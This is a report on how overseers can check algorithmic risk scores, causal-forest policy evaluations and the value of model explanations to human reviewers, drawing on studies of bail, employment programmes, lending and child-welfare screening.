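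To repeat the study by Angelova and colleagues, an overseer would need the court's rota, its rules for assigning cases, and records of later arrests and missed court dates. Checking fairness also requires data on race and gender. The Virginia commission's records contained neither, so Stevenson and Doleac had to match defendants to online court records by details such as name, birth month and date of offence.

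### One defendant's case

Even complete records of this kind can't show whether a court treated one person fairly. Suppose judges refuse diversion to 600 of 1,000 Black defendants whom a score recommends for it, but would have refused 520 if they had treated these defendants like similar white defendants. The court has a serious problem, but the totals don't identify the 80 people who should have had a different result. The number could be higher than 80 if judges were unusually lenient to some of the other Black defendants.

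A judge's overall record also doesn't show conclusively whether a particular override was right. A judge whose overrides usually make things worse may still have been right to detain a defendant who had threatened a witness, and a judge with an excellent record may have misread the file in a given case.

A defendant who appeals needs evidence from the case itself, including the report the judge saw, the transcript and the reasons given. The statistics can help an overseer decide which files to reread first, such as refusals of diversion for Black defendants with very low scores. Sometimes the file will contain an obvious error, such as another person's conviction on the score sheet. If it does not, the judge's stated reasons may be the only evidence of what influenced the decision.

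## Examining statistical models that inform policy

An official deciding whether to keep funding a job-training scheme wants to know what the scheme achieves, and perhaps for whom. The official weighs that against the scheme's cost, other uses for the money and what ministers have promised. A statistical model can help by estimating the scheme's effects, which is a different task from producing a credit or bail score to inform a decision about one person.

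In 1993, the US Congress told states to direct job-search help to unemployed people with a high predicted chance of using up their benefits, as Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum (2026) explain in *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment*. Suppose one claimant has an 80 per cent chance of using up her benefits with or without help, while another's chance falls from 50 to 30 per cent with help. The first claimant is at higher risk, but only the second gains from the programme. Policy evaluation tries to estimate that gain, which researchers call a treatment effect.

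As with Sure Start, nobody can observe this gain for any one person. A lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but an evaluator who estimates that training raised one woman's pay by $1,500 can never check that figure. An overseer therefore has to spend more time examining how the analysts reached the estimate.

### How a causal forest works

A causal forest estimates how the effect of a programme differs between kinds of people. For people with characteristics x, such as 50-year-old women with low past earnings, the quantity it estimates is:

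τ(x) = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with characteristics x

Y(1) is a person's outcome with the programme and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it. The data contain only one of the two for each person, so the forest has to find suitable people to compare.

Suppose analysts have records on 10,000 unemployed people, some of whom took a training course. Those who took it may have had better prospects anyway, so the analysts start with two ordinary prediction models, one for how likely each person was to take the course and one for how much each person would normally earn. They then subtract these predictions from what actually happened. If higher-than-predicted participation tends to go with higher-than-predicted earnings, the course may have helped.

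The software then builds a decision tree from a random part of the sample. It splits people into the two groups whose estimated effects differ most, such as those under 45 and those 45 and over, and keeps splitting the groups until they are small. It uses one set of people to choose the groups and a separate set to estimate the effects, so that a lucky result can't both create a group and inflate its estimated effect. In one final group, 40 people who took the course might earn $24,000 on average and 60 similar people who didn't take it might earn $22,500, which gives an estimated effect of $1,500.

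A single tree depends heavily on who happened to be in its sample, so the software grows thousands of trees from different samples. To estimate the effect for one woman, it counts how often each other person ends up in her final group. It then compares people who took the course with those who did not, giving more weight to those who were often in her group.

This works only if similar people made different choices. *Actionable Insights from Observational Data* (2026), a study of advanced English classes, included such people because the schools let pupils choose whether to enrol. The forest also can't adjust for anything missing from the data. In its *Gender-Based Analysis Plus Exploratory Evaluation Study on Selected Labour Market Programs* (2023), Employment and Social Development Canada lists ability, health and motivation as things its records might not capture. If motivated people are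 more likely to sign up for a course, the forest's estimate of the course's effect will include some of the effect of their motivation.

A randomised trial avoids that problem and also allows a rough check of the forest. An overseer can compare people randomly offered the course with those who were not, first among new participants with the largest predicted gains and then among those with the smallest. If the course's effect is about the same in both groups, the forest has not found a real difference in how much they benefit.

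### Transparency for use and for accountability

Rehill and Biddle contrast accountability, which is transparency for the people subject to a policy, with usability, which is transparency for the analysts and officials who have to learn from the model and catch its mistakes. In their view, accountability includes being able to trace a mistake in the model to the person responsible.

A model has direct power when its output determines what happens to people. Most causal models have only indirect power, but Rehill and Biddle think they can still do harm. Poor modelling can give an official false evidence, and the remedy is better analysis. The form of the results can also steer an official towards a particular kind of policy, so they need to be presented with more care. An official may also understand the evidence perfectly and still choose an unfair policy. Changing the model would not fix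 that problem, which is a matter for voters and courts.

### The Australian education study

Rehill and Biddle tried out methods for explaining a causal forest on one that estimates how much more Australians earn for each extra year of education, which is relevant to setting the school leaving age. They grew 50,000 trees using 2021–22 survey data on 15,360 people, with 34 variables describing each person's background. The average gain was A$5,753 a year, with a standard error of A$316, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly A$5,100 to A$6,400.

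The researchers first used SHAP, the method that divided a refused loan applicant's risk among her details. Here it shows how much each of a person's characteristics moves their estimated gain above or below the average. One man born in 1963 had an estimated gain almost double the average. His age and sex raised the estimate, and having left home at 15 lowered it slightly. Across the sample, estimated gains tended to be larger for men, middle-aged people and people whose parents had high-status jobs. The calculation was so slow that the researchers ran it on a smaller forest of 1,000 trees, built with different software. They also doubt that SHAP suits causal forests, which use trees to choose which people to compare instead of simply averaging the trees' predictions.

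The other tool, variable importance, counts how often the trees split on each variable and gives early splits more weight. Date of birth accounted for 52 per cent of the total and sex for 8 per cent. An analyst can use these figures to decide where to look next, but not to determine whether older people gained more or less. Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander origin had an importance of zero to three decimal places. An overseer shouldn't take this as evidence that Indigenous Australians gain as much as everyone else, because the trees can rarely split on a characteristic that few respondents share.

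Rehill and Biddle think both tools are more useful for analysts than for accountability. SHAP can produce thousands of individual explanations without showing which ones a minister noticed, generalised from or ignored.

They also summarised the forest in a linear equation. In the equation, women gain $2,954 less than men from each extra year of education, and the gain falls by about $47 for each later year of birth. They think an overseer could examine a summary like this instead of the forest if a minister had relied on the summary alone.

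But the equation can only represent the effect of age as a straight line, so it implies that the oldest people gain most, whereas the SHAP results show the largest gains in middle age. An overseer who examined only the equation would miss this peak. Rehill and Biddle warn that a linear summary can mislead when it is used alone.

Replacing the forest with a single tree also had a drawback, because the tree's estimates differed from the full forest's by more than 50 per cent on average. A tree trained to imitate the forest came much closer, about as close as a forest of 100 trees. On the researchers' measure of fit, it removed roughly nine tenths of the loss caused by using one tree. They still judged the trade-off poor, partly because ordinary regression is already easy to interpret. That seems a little harsh in the case of the imitation tree, provided it is small enough for someone to read.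 They also used the full forest as their benchmark because nobody knows the true effects, so a tree whose estimates differ from the forest's is not necessarily further from the truth.

### Why equal estimates can hide a failing programme

Suppose a training course raises annual earnings by $2,000 for 9,000 people who speak the majority language, but by only $300 for 1,000 people who struggle to follow the teacher. Some fairness methods for predictive models would push the two groups' estimates together. A minister might then see an estimated gain of about $1,830 for both groups and have no reason to pay for classes in another language.

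Suppose software offers places only to people with an estimated gain above $1,000. The accurate estimates would exclude the entire minority. Rehill and Biddle accept that fairness constraints become useful here because the model directly determines who gets a place. A constraint could guarantee the minority a fair share of places, but it would not help anyone follow the lessons, so the overseer would still need to see the unadjusted estimates.

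A real difference between groups can also be misread when one label covers different treatments. Rehill and Biddle describe a vocational programme in which men were more likely to train for trades and women for lower-paid service jobs. An analyst who recorded both simply as "training" might conclude that women benefit less from it, when they tended to take different courses. The overseer should therefore ask what each group received.

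### Rules that assign people to programmes

Rehill and Biddle knew of no government that let a causal model assign people to programmes, and they did not think governments should aim for this. Researchers are developing methods for doing so, called policy learning. These methods estimate how each person would fare in each programme, then search for the assignment rule with the best average result.

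*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy-learning method that produces short decision trees, which a caseworker or claimant could follow. The method, tested on Swiss records of unemployed people, aims to make a person's assignment independent of characteristics such as sex. Because past earnings and other details partly reveal a person's sex, the method adjusts those details before fitting the tree, then translates the tree back into the original units so that people can read it.

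For example, a rule might divide people at the middle of the earnings range for their sex. In francs, this could mean a cut-off of 60,000 for men and 48,000 for women. An overseer could then see exactly what the rule does, including that it treats a man and a woman on the same pay differently, which may need its own legal justification.

In the Swiss data, the fairness requirement reduced average employment chances only slightly. It also moved people between programmes, and most of those who gained or lost had weaker ties to the labour market. Bearth and colleagues designed their method for equal access to programmes, but a government might care more about equal results afterwards. An overseer should ask which aim the government chose and who lost from it.

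If nobody reviews each claimant's case before such a rule takes effect, the decision is fully automated, and the overseer should test the rule as thoroughly as it would a lender's model. The agency won't have repayment records to use in the test, but it could assign a small random share of people without the rule and compare their later employment with everyone else's.

### Choices the official never sees

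Rhode Island's programme for unemployed people shows how much an estimate can depend on one choice in the analysis. Each week from February 2022 to September 2023, the state randomly selected about 150 new claimants, later 135, who had to meet a job coach or risk losing their benefits. Li and colleagues studied 23,549 claimants. Those selected earned an average of $29 a year more than those not selected, a difference well within chance. When the researchers compared claimants only with others from the same week and then averaged the weekly results, the gain was $1,153.

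The state had selected roughly the same number of people however many applied, so in busy weeks most applicants ended up in the comparison group. Those weeks also had higher-earning applicants. (One sentence in the paper reverses this pattern, but the plotted data and the results agree.)

An invented two-week example shows the effect. In the quiet week, 200 people apply and would earn $30,000 on average without help. In the busy week, 450 apply and would earn $36,000. The state selects 150 each week, and the programme raises each selected claimant's pay by $1,000. The selected claimants then average $34,000 and the others about $35,100, so the programme appears to reduce pay.

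Li and colleagues had published in advance their plan to compare people within the same week, so they are unlikely to have picked the method for its result. Other evaluators have been less careful. The US labor department's evidence clearinghouse gives its top rating to 13 publicly available studies of similar programmes. In six of them, participants were selected in batches, and by Li and colleagues' account only two of those six adjusted for this properly. States must spend at least a quarter of their federal grants for these programmes on services backed by strong evidence, or be running an evaluation that could supply it. Failing to adjust for batches could therefore lead to a useful programme losing its funding. SHAP would not prevent this, because it would only explain how the model reached the wrong estimate.

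The Australian study involved similar choices. The survey offered 6,993 possible variables, and Rehill and Biddle used only 34 because most of the others could reflect events after a person's education. Adjusting for current occupation, for example, would hide some of the benefit of education, which raises pay partly by getting people into better jobs. They also filled in missing answers with the median, which they considered acceptable for a demonstration but not for a serious study.

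They checked their work by shuffling years of education among the respondents, which should make the effect disappear. The estimated effect fell to $9. Shuffling incomes instead gave −$716, which is within the range of chance but made them suspect that one of the preliminary models fitted less well. An overseer can easily request such tests, but they can't reveal a missing variable. If able people stay in education longer and also earn more, shuffling breaks that connection too, so the model passes the test even though ability explains part of the $5,753.

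Rehill and Biddle worry that the ease of running a causal forest on existing records will tempt analysts to skip the harder work of finding or running an experiment. Rhode Island did both, and its forest estimated a wage gain for every claimant, with larger gains for older and lower-paid workers. These estimates are averages for people with the same recorded characteristics, so some individuals could still have lost wages. The researchers also fitted a separate forest to each week, typically with fewer than 300 people, and small samples make it hard to detect a group that does badly.

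### How Canada uses causal forests

As far as Rehill and Biddle knew, no government had yet used causal machine learning to make policy. They had found one case of a government using it for research, a partnership between the education directorate in Canberra and academics studying pupils' wellbeing. But Canada's employment department, Employment and Social Development Canada, had also tested a version called the Modified Causal Forest by March 2023. It followed people who had joined two employment programmes between 2010 and 2012. Most groups gained, and most differences between men and women were not statistically significant. The department thought such results could help it decide where to spend money, but described the study as exploratory.

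In *Cost-benefit analysis for labour market programs* (2026), a set of slides, the department reports that it recently began using forests in its regular evaluations, in place of an older way of matching participants with similar non-participants. It used them, for example, in its *Evaluation of the Opportunities Fund for Persons with Disabilities, 2025* (2025), which examined a fund that pays organisations to help disabled people find work. According to the executive summary, participants earned $1,180 a year more than similar non-participants over five years and were 3.7 percentage points more likely to have a job. Each dollar spent returned $1.31.

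According to the slides, the employment effect was statistically significant, but the estimated $1,180 earnings gain was not, even at the lenient 10 per cent level. The executive summary leaves this out. The $1.31 return depends partly on that earnings estimate, but Employment and Social Development Canada tested the return's robustness by raising the programme's costs by 20 per cent, without varying the effect on earnings. An official who read only the summary would have had little reason to ask what the return would be if the true gain were $500.

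It also matters that the "non-participants" in the comparison group were disabled people who had received basic employment assistance under another scheme. The fund's own employment assistance service raised earnings by an estimated $196, which was not significant, and over ten years its costs exceeded its benefits by $2,252 per participant. This could mean that the service does little, or that it does about as much as the basic help the comparison group received.

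The forest's influence on the department's later decisions is hard to see. Wage subsidies raised earnings by an estimated $2,489 and skills training by $2,262, yet neither of the evaluation's two recommendations was to move money towards them. One was to give more support to people who face complex barriers, and the other was to improve publicity and simplify the application process. The evaluators based these recommendations on barriers to work and low awareness, which they also explored in interviews and focus groups. This looks like a fairly weak form of indirect power. The evaluators may have had good reason not to rank the services, since different people use them.

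### Deference and the pull towards targeting

Rehill and Biddle had no direct evidence of automation bias among officials who use causal models. They inferred the risk from research on people using predictions. An overseer can't calculate an override rate for a one-off decision, but can ask the official which result would have changed the decision. If the official would have funded the scheme whatever the estimate was, they did not defer to the model. An official who can't explain anything about the estimate except its size may have deferred to it.

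Training materials can encourage too much confidence. *A Practical Guide to Implement Modified Causal Forests in Estimating Causal Impacts* (2026), slides from a Canadian government workshop, works through artificial data on a training course. The average participant gained 662 in earnings. The slides describe the 83 per cent of participants with individual estimates above zero as better off, and the 17 per cent with estimates below zero as worse off. But if the course had raised everyone's earnings by 662, estimates with a standard error of 700 would still put about 17 per cent of people below zero. A separate test in the slides suggests that the effects do vary, so some participants may have lost earnings, but the share could be quite different from 17 per cent.

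The same example illustrates another of Rehill and Biddle's concerns, that detailed estimates will tempt officials to restrict programmes to the people who gain most. The course in the slides was meant particularly for low-skilled people, but the group with the largest estimated gains was mostly women in their forties with university degrees and strong work records. If officials ranked applicants by expected gain, they would give the places to people the course was not designed for.

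A low effect can result from disadvantage. Rehill and Biddle cite a study in Niger in which very poor people benefited more from cash transfers sent by mobile phone than from those paid in physical cash. People without mobile coverage would gain less from such a scheme, which is a reason to improve coverage or deliver the money differently. Rehill and Biddle also argue that forests seem to distinguish between people more finely than they can, because the usual margins of error do not account for mistakes in the preliminary models.

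The cost of assessing applicants can exceed the net benefit of targeting a programme. Suppose a programme costs $800 a person and serves 10,000 people, 2,000 of whom gain only $600 each. Excluding those 2,000 saves $1.6 million and loses $1.2 million in benefits, a net gain of $400,000. If assessing each of the 10,000 applicants costs $50, that gain becomes a loss of $100,000, before counting any stigma or loss of public support.

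There is little evidence yet on whether using forests leads governments in this direction. Rehill and Biddle point to energy-saving campaigns in which researchers used forests to work out who should not receive a prompt. The Canadian recommendations instead favoured more help for people who find it hardest to get work.

### What the record should contain

Someone reviewing a policy years later must be able to follow the evidence from the data to the decision. The analysts should keep their original plan, the data, the code and every version of the analysis they ran, with reasons for any change. The record should identify the comparison group in plain words and explain why the analysts left out important variables. In the Rhode Island case, the record would include both the $29 and the $1,153 figures.

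As in a court, the overseer also needs an exact, dated copy of what the decision-maker read. That document should give the margin of error beside each main estimate and include unwelcome findings, such as the finding on police cautions that was missing from the minister's reply about Sure Start. If officials relied on a linear equation or a chart, the analysts should record where it differs from the forest model's results.

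The official should then write down which findings and other evidence influenced the decision, and why they set aside any important estimate. A few sentences written at the time are more useful than an interview five years later. If the estimates affect who is eligible, the record should also state the rule, give the number of people it excludes from each group, and name someone who can change it.

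Canada already publishes part of such a record. Employment and Social Development Canada describes its method in an appendix and lists the actions it will take, with deadlines and the officials responsible. A public register also shows that a briefing note, *Evaluation of the Opportunities Fund for Persons with Disabilities* (2025), went to a senior associate deputy minister "For Decision" in December 2025. The entry doesn't include the advice, so the public can't tell whether the note mentioned that the $1,180 was uncertain, but an auditor with access to the file could.

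The record should also set out how the government will check the results. The department plans pilot projects by April 2028 for people who need longer or more intensive help. If the pilots are oversubscribed and the department chooses participants at random from the applicants, evaluators won't have to guess how motivated the participants were.

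## Checking whether explanations help the person who decides

Model transparency could still matter in a joint decision if it helped the person catch the model's mistakes, such as a misread income. In repeated tests since 2018, explanations have usually failed to make final decisions more accurate, and have sometimes made people more likely to follow the model's mistakes. A few recent results are more encouraging.

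### Understanding, agreement and accuracy

An explanation may help an officer understand the model, make her follow it more often, or help her follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers need to measure these effects separately, because an officer can understand a model better and follow it more often without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

In the invented example below, officers review 1,000 applications, and the model is right about 800 of them.

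| | Recommendation only | With a persuasive explanation | With a useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 800) | 720 | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 200) | 120 | 160 | 100 |
| Officers agree with the model | 84% | 92% | 86% |
| Final decision is right | 80% | 80% | 86% |

With the persuasive explanation, officers follow 40 more right recommendations and 40 more wrong ones, so agreement rises by 8 percentage points and accuracy stays the same. The useful explanation raises agreement by only 2 points but accuracy by 6, so a lender that tracked only agreement would wrongly choose the persuasive one.

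The model in this example is no more accurate than the officers. If it were much more accurate, the officers would make fewer errors by following it more often, even if they couldn't tell when to trust it. But the lender could then get the same benefit, without paying the officers' salaries, by dropping the review.

### Early experiments with simple models and risk scores

Understanding is the easiest of these effects to produce. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand, or to say how it would change if one input changed. Participants made more mistakes when the calculation had more steps, which supports using short scorecards if the aim is for officers to follow the calculation.

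Understanding how a model works does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) varied how many factors a model used and whether people could see inside it. They measured how well people could predict the model's output, how far they departed from it and whether they noticed the model's errors. A later summary by Green and Chen reports that people did no better with simple models than with black boxes. In a task estimating house prices, the average error was $331,000 for people working alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone.

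Risk scores gave similar results. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 members of the public estimated the chance that each of 25 real defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. Some also saw a risk score about as accurate as COMPAS, but their predictions were less accurate than the score. More confident people tended to predict less accurately, and people's opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. The score also raised their estimates about 26 per cent more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones.

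*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) extended the work to loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the score. Almost all of them improved people's predictions, but people did not adjust their reliance to how well the score was performing under any of them. The participants were laypeople, so judges and loan officers may behave differently.

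Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, also warn that a score could make officials focus on risk at the expense of other values. In sentencing, a clearer explanation of the risk might worsen this imbalance.

### When people and AI are equally good

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) identified a weakness in earlier studies that seemed to favour explanations. In every study they listed, the AI alone did better than people working with it, so an explanation could seem helpful simply because it persuaded people to copy the AI.

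They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

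On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the table. The book reviews were an exception. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors led people to rely on the AI less.

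The researchers also tried presenting the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but were no more accurate overall. An officer who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

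People's own skill at the task mattered more. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with an AI that scored 73 per cent on its own. When people had to detect fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with an AI that also scored 73 per cent on its own, so the AI did better without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a lender might gain more from training its officers to read accounts than from adding a chart to their screens.

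The average covers very different tasks and kinds of explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues think some combinations may work better than others, but they had too few studies to tell. Their result is a good reason not to assume that an explanation will help, but it is weaker evidence against any particular kind.

### Explanations written by language models

Since then, language models have made it easy to explain a prediction in prose. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, describe work by Martens and others in which prose versions of SHAP explanations greatly improved people's understanding of a model, but people's own decisions matched the model's no more often than before.

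Marusich and colleagues then tested accuracy with 320 people, who judged either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Three quarters also saw its explanations, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy was about the same in every group. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an unplanned analysis suggested that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. People also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

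Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the value of an explanation depended on the task. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when people saw the AI's answer. When they then saw its explanation, accuracy was almost unchanged at 49 per cent, but they became more confident, which they had not done after seeing the answer.

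In a second study of visual puzzles, explanations again produced no significant gain. But on LSAT questions, explanations written by ChatGPT-5 helped a lot. The AI answered 60 per cent of the chosen questions correctly.

| What people saw | Catch rate | False override rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 35.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
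| Answer and expert's explanation | 36.2% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% |

People who read the AI's explanations corrected more of its mistakes and changed fewer of its right answers to wrong ones, so they were not simply following it more. They were also more accurate than the AI alone, though they still missed over half of its errors.

The study was small, with 20 people in each group answering ten questions. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and the catch rate, probably because one was copied by mistake. The gap in accuracy is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but other researchers should repeat the experiment before a regulator relies on the result.

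The tasks may differ because a reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, whereas a description of a visual pattern may be harder to verify. The expert explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues, who had kept them to two sentences, so they may have given readers less to check. The loan evaluators described earlier likewise benefited from spotting reasons that did not fit the recommendation. A loan officer can easily check "recorded income: €400" against a payslip, but not "job history lowered the score by 30 points", even if it describes the model correctly.

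### What a person's final say adds

People can also be more willing to accept a model's output when a person is involved, whether or not that person improves it. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) studied 292 people, just over half of them ETH Zurich students. Participants predicted how 20 American pupils had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil. They could choose a prediction from a statistical model or another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average.

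Participants who had to accept the prediction unchanged chose the model 66 per cent of the time, and those who could adjust it chose it 7 percentage points more often. But their adjustments increased the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. They were also less likely to change badly wrong predictions than nearly right ones, and changed them by less.

Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an emergency brake. That seems a little harsh, because participants had only the facts the model had used. Predictions were badly wrong when a pupil did much better or worse than the profile suggested, and participants could not have known that from the profile. The experiment is better evidence that the power to adjust predictions is of little use without additional information.

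Professionals did somewhat better in a field experiment at a large German savings bank, reported in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-seven bankers advised on whether to invest in personal loans. Each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and then gave a final recommendation. The bankers' final advice differed from the AI's in 30 per cent of cases and was right 3 percentage points less often. That gap was not statistically significant, and with so few bankers the true effect could plausibly be anything from an 8-point loss in accuracy to a small gain.

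The researchers then gave 130 of the bank's customers advice on ten loans. The AI's advice and the advice from bankers with AI were each right about seven of the loans. Yet customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew a banker was involved, and they earned more as a result. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people felt more emotional trust in a banker, rather than believing the banker made the advice more accurate.

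Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could harm customers if the AI were unreliable. An overseer should therefore not treat customers' acceptance of a reviewed decision as evidence that the review improved it.

### What else a reviewer could see

Lenders could show officers how certain the model is instead of why it reached its result. On all three tasks in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 study, in which information about uncertainty led to better decisions than a prediction alone. But probabilities did not improve accuracy on Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions, and the loan specialists described earlier did better with a coarsened score than with an exact probability.

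Confidence figures also have to be accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that their model's figures were unreliable and had to correct them before the experiment. An overseer should check that these figures are calibrated, just as it should check a credit model's risk estimates.

Another option is to tell reviewers where the model tends to fail. An officer who knows the model is wrong about 25 per cent of self-employed applicants but only 6 per cent of salaried ones can spend more time on the self-employed. Some participants in the bird experiment saw similar information about the AI's accuracy on different types of image, but the combined result doesn't show how much that information contributed.

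Officials in the Catalan prison system use RisCanvi, a tool that estimates inmates' risk of reoffending. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that officials disagreed with the tool only 3.2 per cent of the time, although just 18 per cent of inmates it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. The system does not show officials the 18 per cent figure, which could matter to their decisions, and an explanation of one inmate's score would not reveal it. The 3.2 per cent figure covers all risk levels, so it does not show how often officials accepted high ratings.

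A court or lender could also withhold the score until the reviewer has made a first judgement. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people, who judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictitious AI gave the wrong assessment in the last case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66 per cent got it right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the assessment first.

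The advantage mostly disappeared once people could see the AI's assessment. When they had to confirm or change it, 43 per cent of those who had judged first chose the right answer, compared with 34 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Other evidence is mixed. Agudo and colleagues report that Green and Chen's participants were most accurate when they judged first, but the doctors reading heart recordings, discussed earlier, did not improve overall.

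Recording a person's first judgement also helps an overseer tell whether the AI influenced them, even if it does not improve the decision. Yang and colleagues could tell that the AI had influenced the bankers because they had each banker's view from before and after seeing the AI's rating.

### Testing an explanation before requiring it

A regulator should test explanations on the reviewers who will use them before requiring lenders to provide them. The test needs files with known answers, such as the planted cases described earlier.

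The regulator should randomly assign officers to see the recommendation alone, the recommendation with the model's confidence, or the recommendation with both the confidence and an explanation. Comparing officers who see explanations with officers who have no model would be misleading on its own. In Cohen and colleagues' first study, the explanation would have appeared to produce a 12-point gain that came entirely from the AI's answer.

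Another group of officers could see explanations taken from other files. If they accept recommendations just as readily with a mismatched explanation, they are probably responding to its presence rather than its content. The test should use closed files so that no applicant's loan depends on the result.

The main results should be the catch rate, the false override rate and the time spent on each file. Officers' opinions can help improve the layout, but they are a poor measure of whether the explanation works. Participants' opinions matched their performance on the LSAT questions, but in the first puzzle study people grew more confident without becoming more accurate.

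An explanation can raise the catch rate and still increase the total number of mistakes if it also raises the false override rate. Suppose it raises the catch rate from 30 to 40 per cent and the false override rate from 2 to 3 per cent. If officers review 10,000 files and the model is wrong on 10 per cent of them, they will correct 100 more mistakes and add 90. If the model is wrong on 5 per cent, they will correct 50 more and add 95. The regulator should therefore calculate the net effect using each lender's own error rate. It should also compare groups of applicants, since Green and Chen's participants responded differently to the same score depending on the defendant's race.

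The test would need about 350 wrong recommendations in each group of officers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise in the catch rate. If each officer's test files include ten of these, the regulator needs at least 35 officers per group, and more if their skills differ much. Few small lenders have that many officers, so several could run the test together.

An explanation that fails the test may still be useful to an auditor, or the law may require that the applicant receive it, but the regulator should not count it as a safeguard against the model's errors. A bail court could run a similar test by adding explanations to a random selection of risk reports. In sentencing, the same test would show only whether explanations change sentences.

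Analysts could instead give officials who use policy evaluations copies of past evaluations, some with a planted flaw such as an unsuitable comparison group. If officials who also see a SHAP chart find the flaw no more often than those who don't, the analysts should try a different explanation, such as a plain description of who was compared with whom.

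## Whether human review justifies looking less closely at the model

If reviewers reliably notice a model's mistakes, an overseer may have less reason to examine the model itself. Rehill and Biddle's claim about human decision-makers depends partly on how often reviewers catch mistakes, which researchers can measure. But a person harmed by a decision may have a right to examine the model even if reviewers catch most of its mistakes.

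One reason to concentrate on the joint process is that a score's effect depends on how people use it. In Dane County, for example, nobody could have learned from the PSA's formula how rarely it would change the commissioner's bail decisions. People may also have information that the model lacks, and some of the best evidence that they can use it to correct a faulty score comes from a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania.

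### Screeners who noticed a faulty score

In Allegheny County, hotline staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. One of its two models estimates the chance that the county will place the child outside the home, and the other estimates the chance of a further report. Staff see the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

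The county later discovered that a fault had sometimes made the software enter a zero when a family's records showed, for example, past involvement with child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off. Deliberately showing staff false scores in real child-abuse cases would be unethical, so the accident provided rare evidence. The study used records from 2015 to 2017, covering 11,802 reports that staff were free to investigate or not.

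Staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports with a recalculated placement score of 18 or more.

They also seem to have noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases that had been scored too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. When a report should have had a placement score of 18 or more, showing a score more than 12 points too low made little difference to whether they investigated it.

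Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the reports that the screen mistakenly flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged reports. They dismissed somewhat under 34 per cent of the correctly flagged reports, but this was not necessarily an error, because staff also had to consider what the caller had said and whether the county had recently investigated the family.

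De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could open the county's records themselves and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, but they could not test either explanation. If that earlier experience was the reason, staff who have only worked with the score may do worse.

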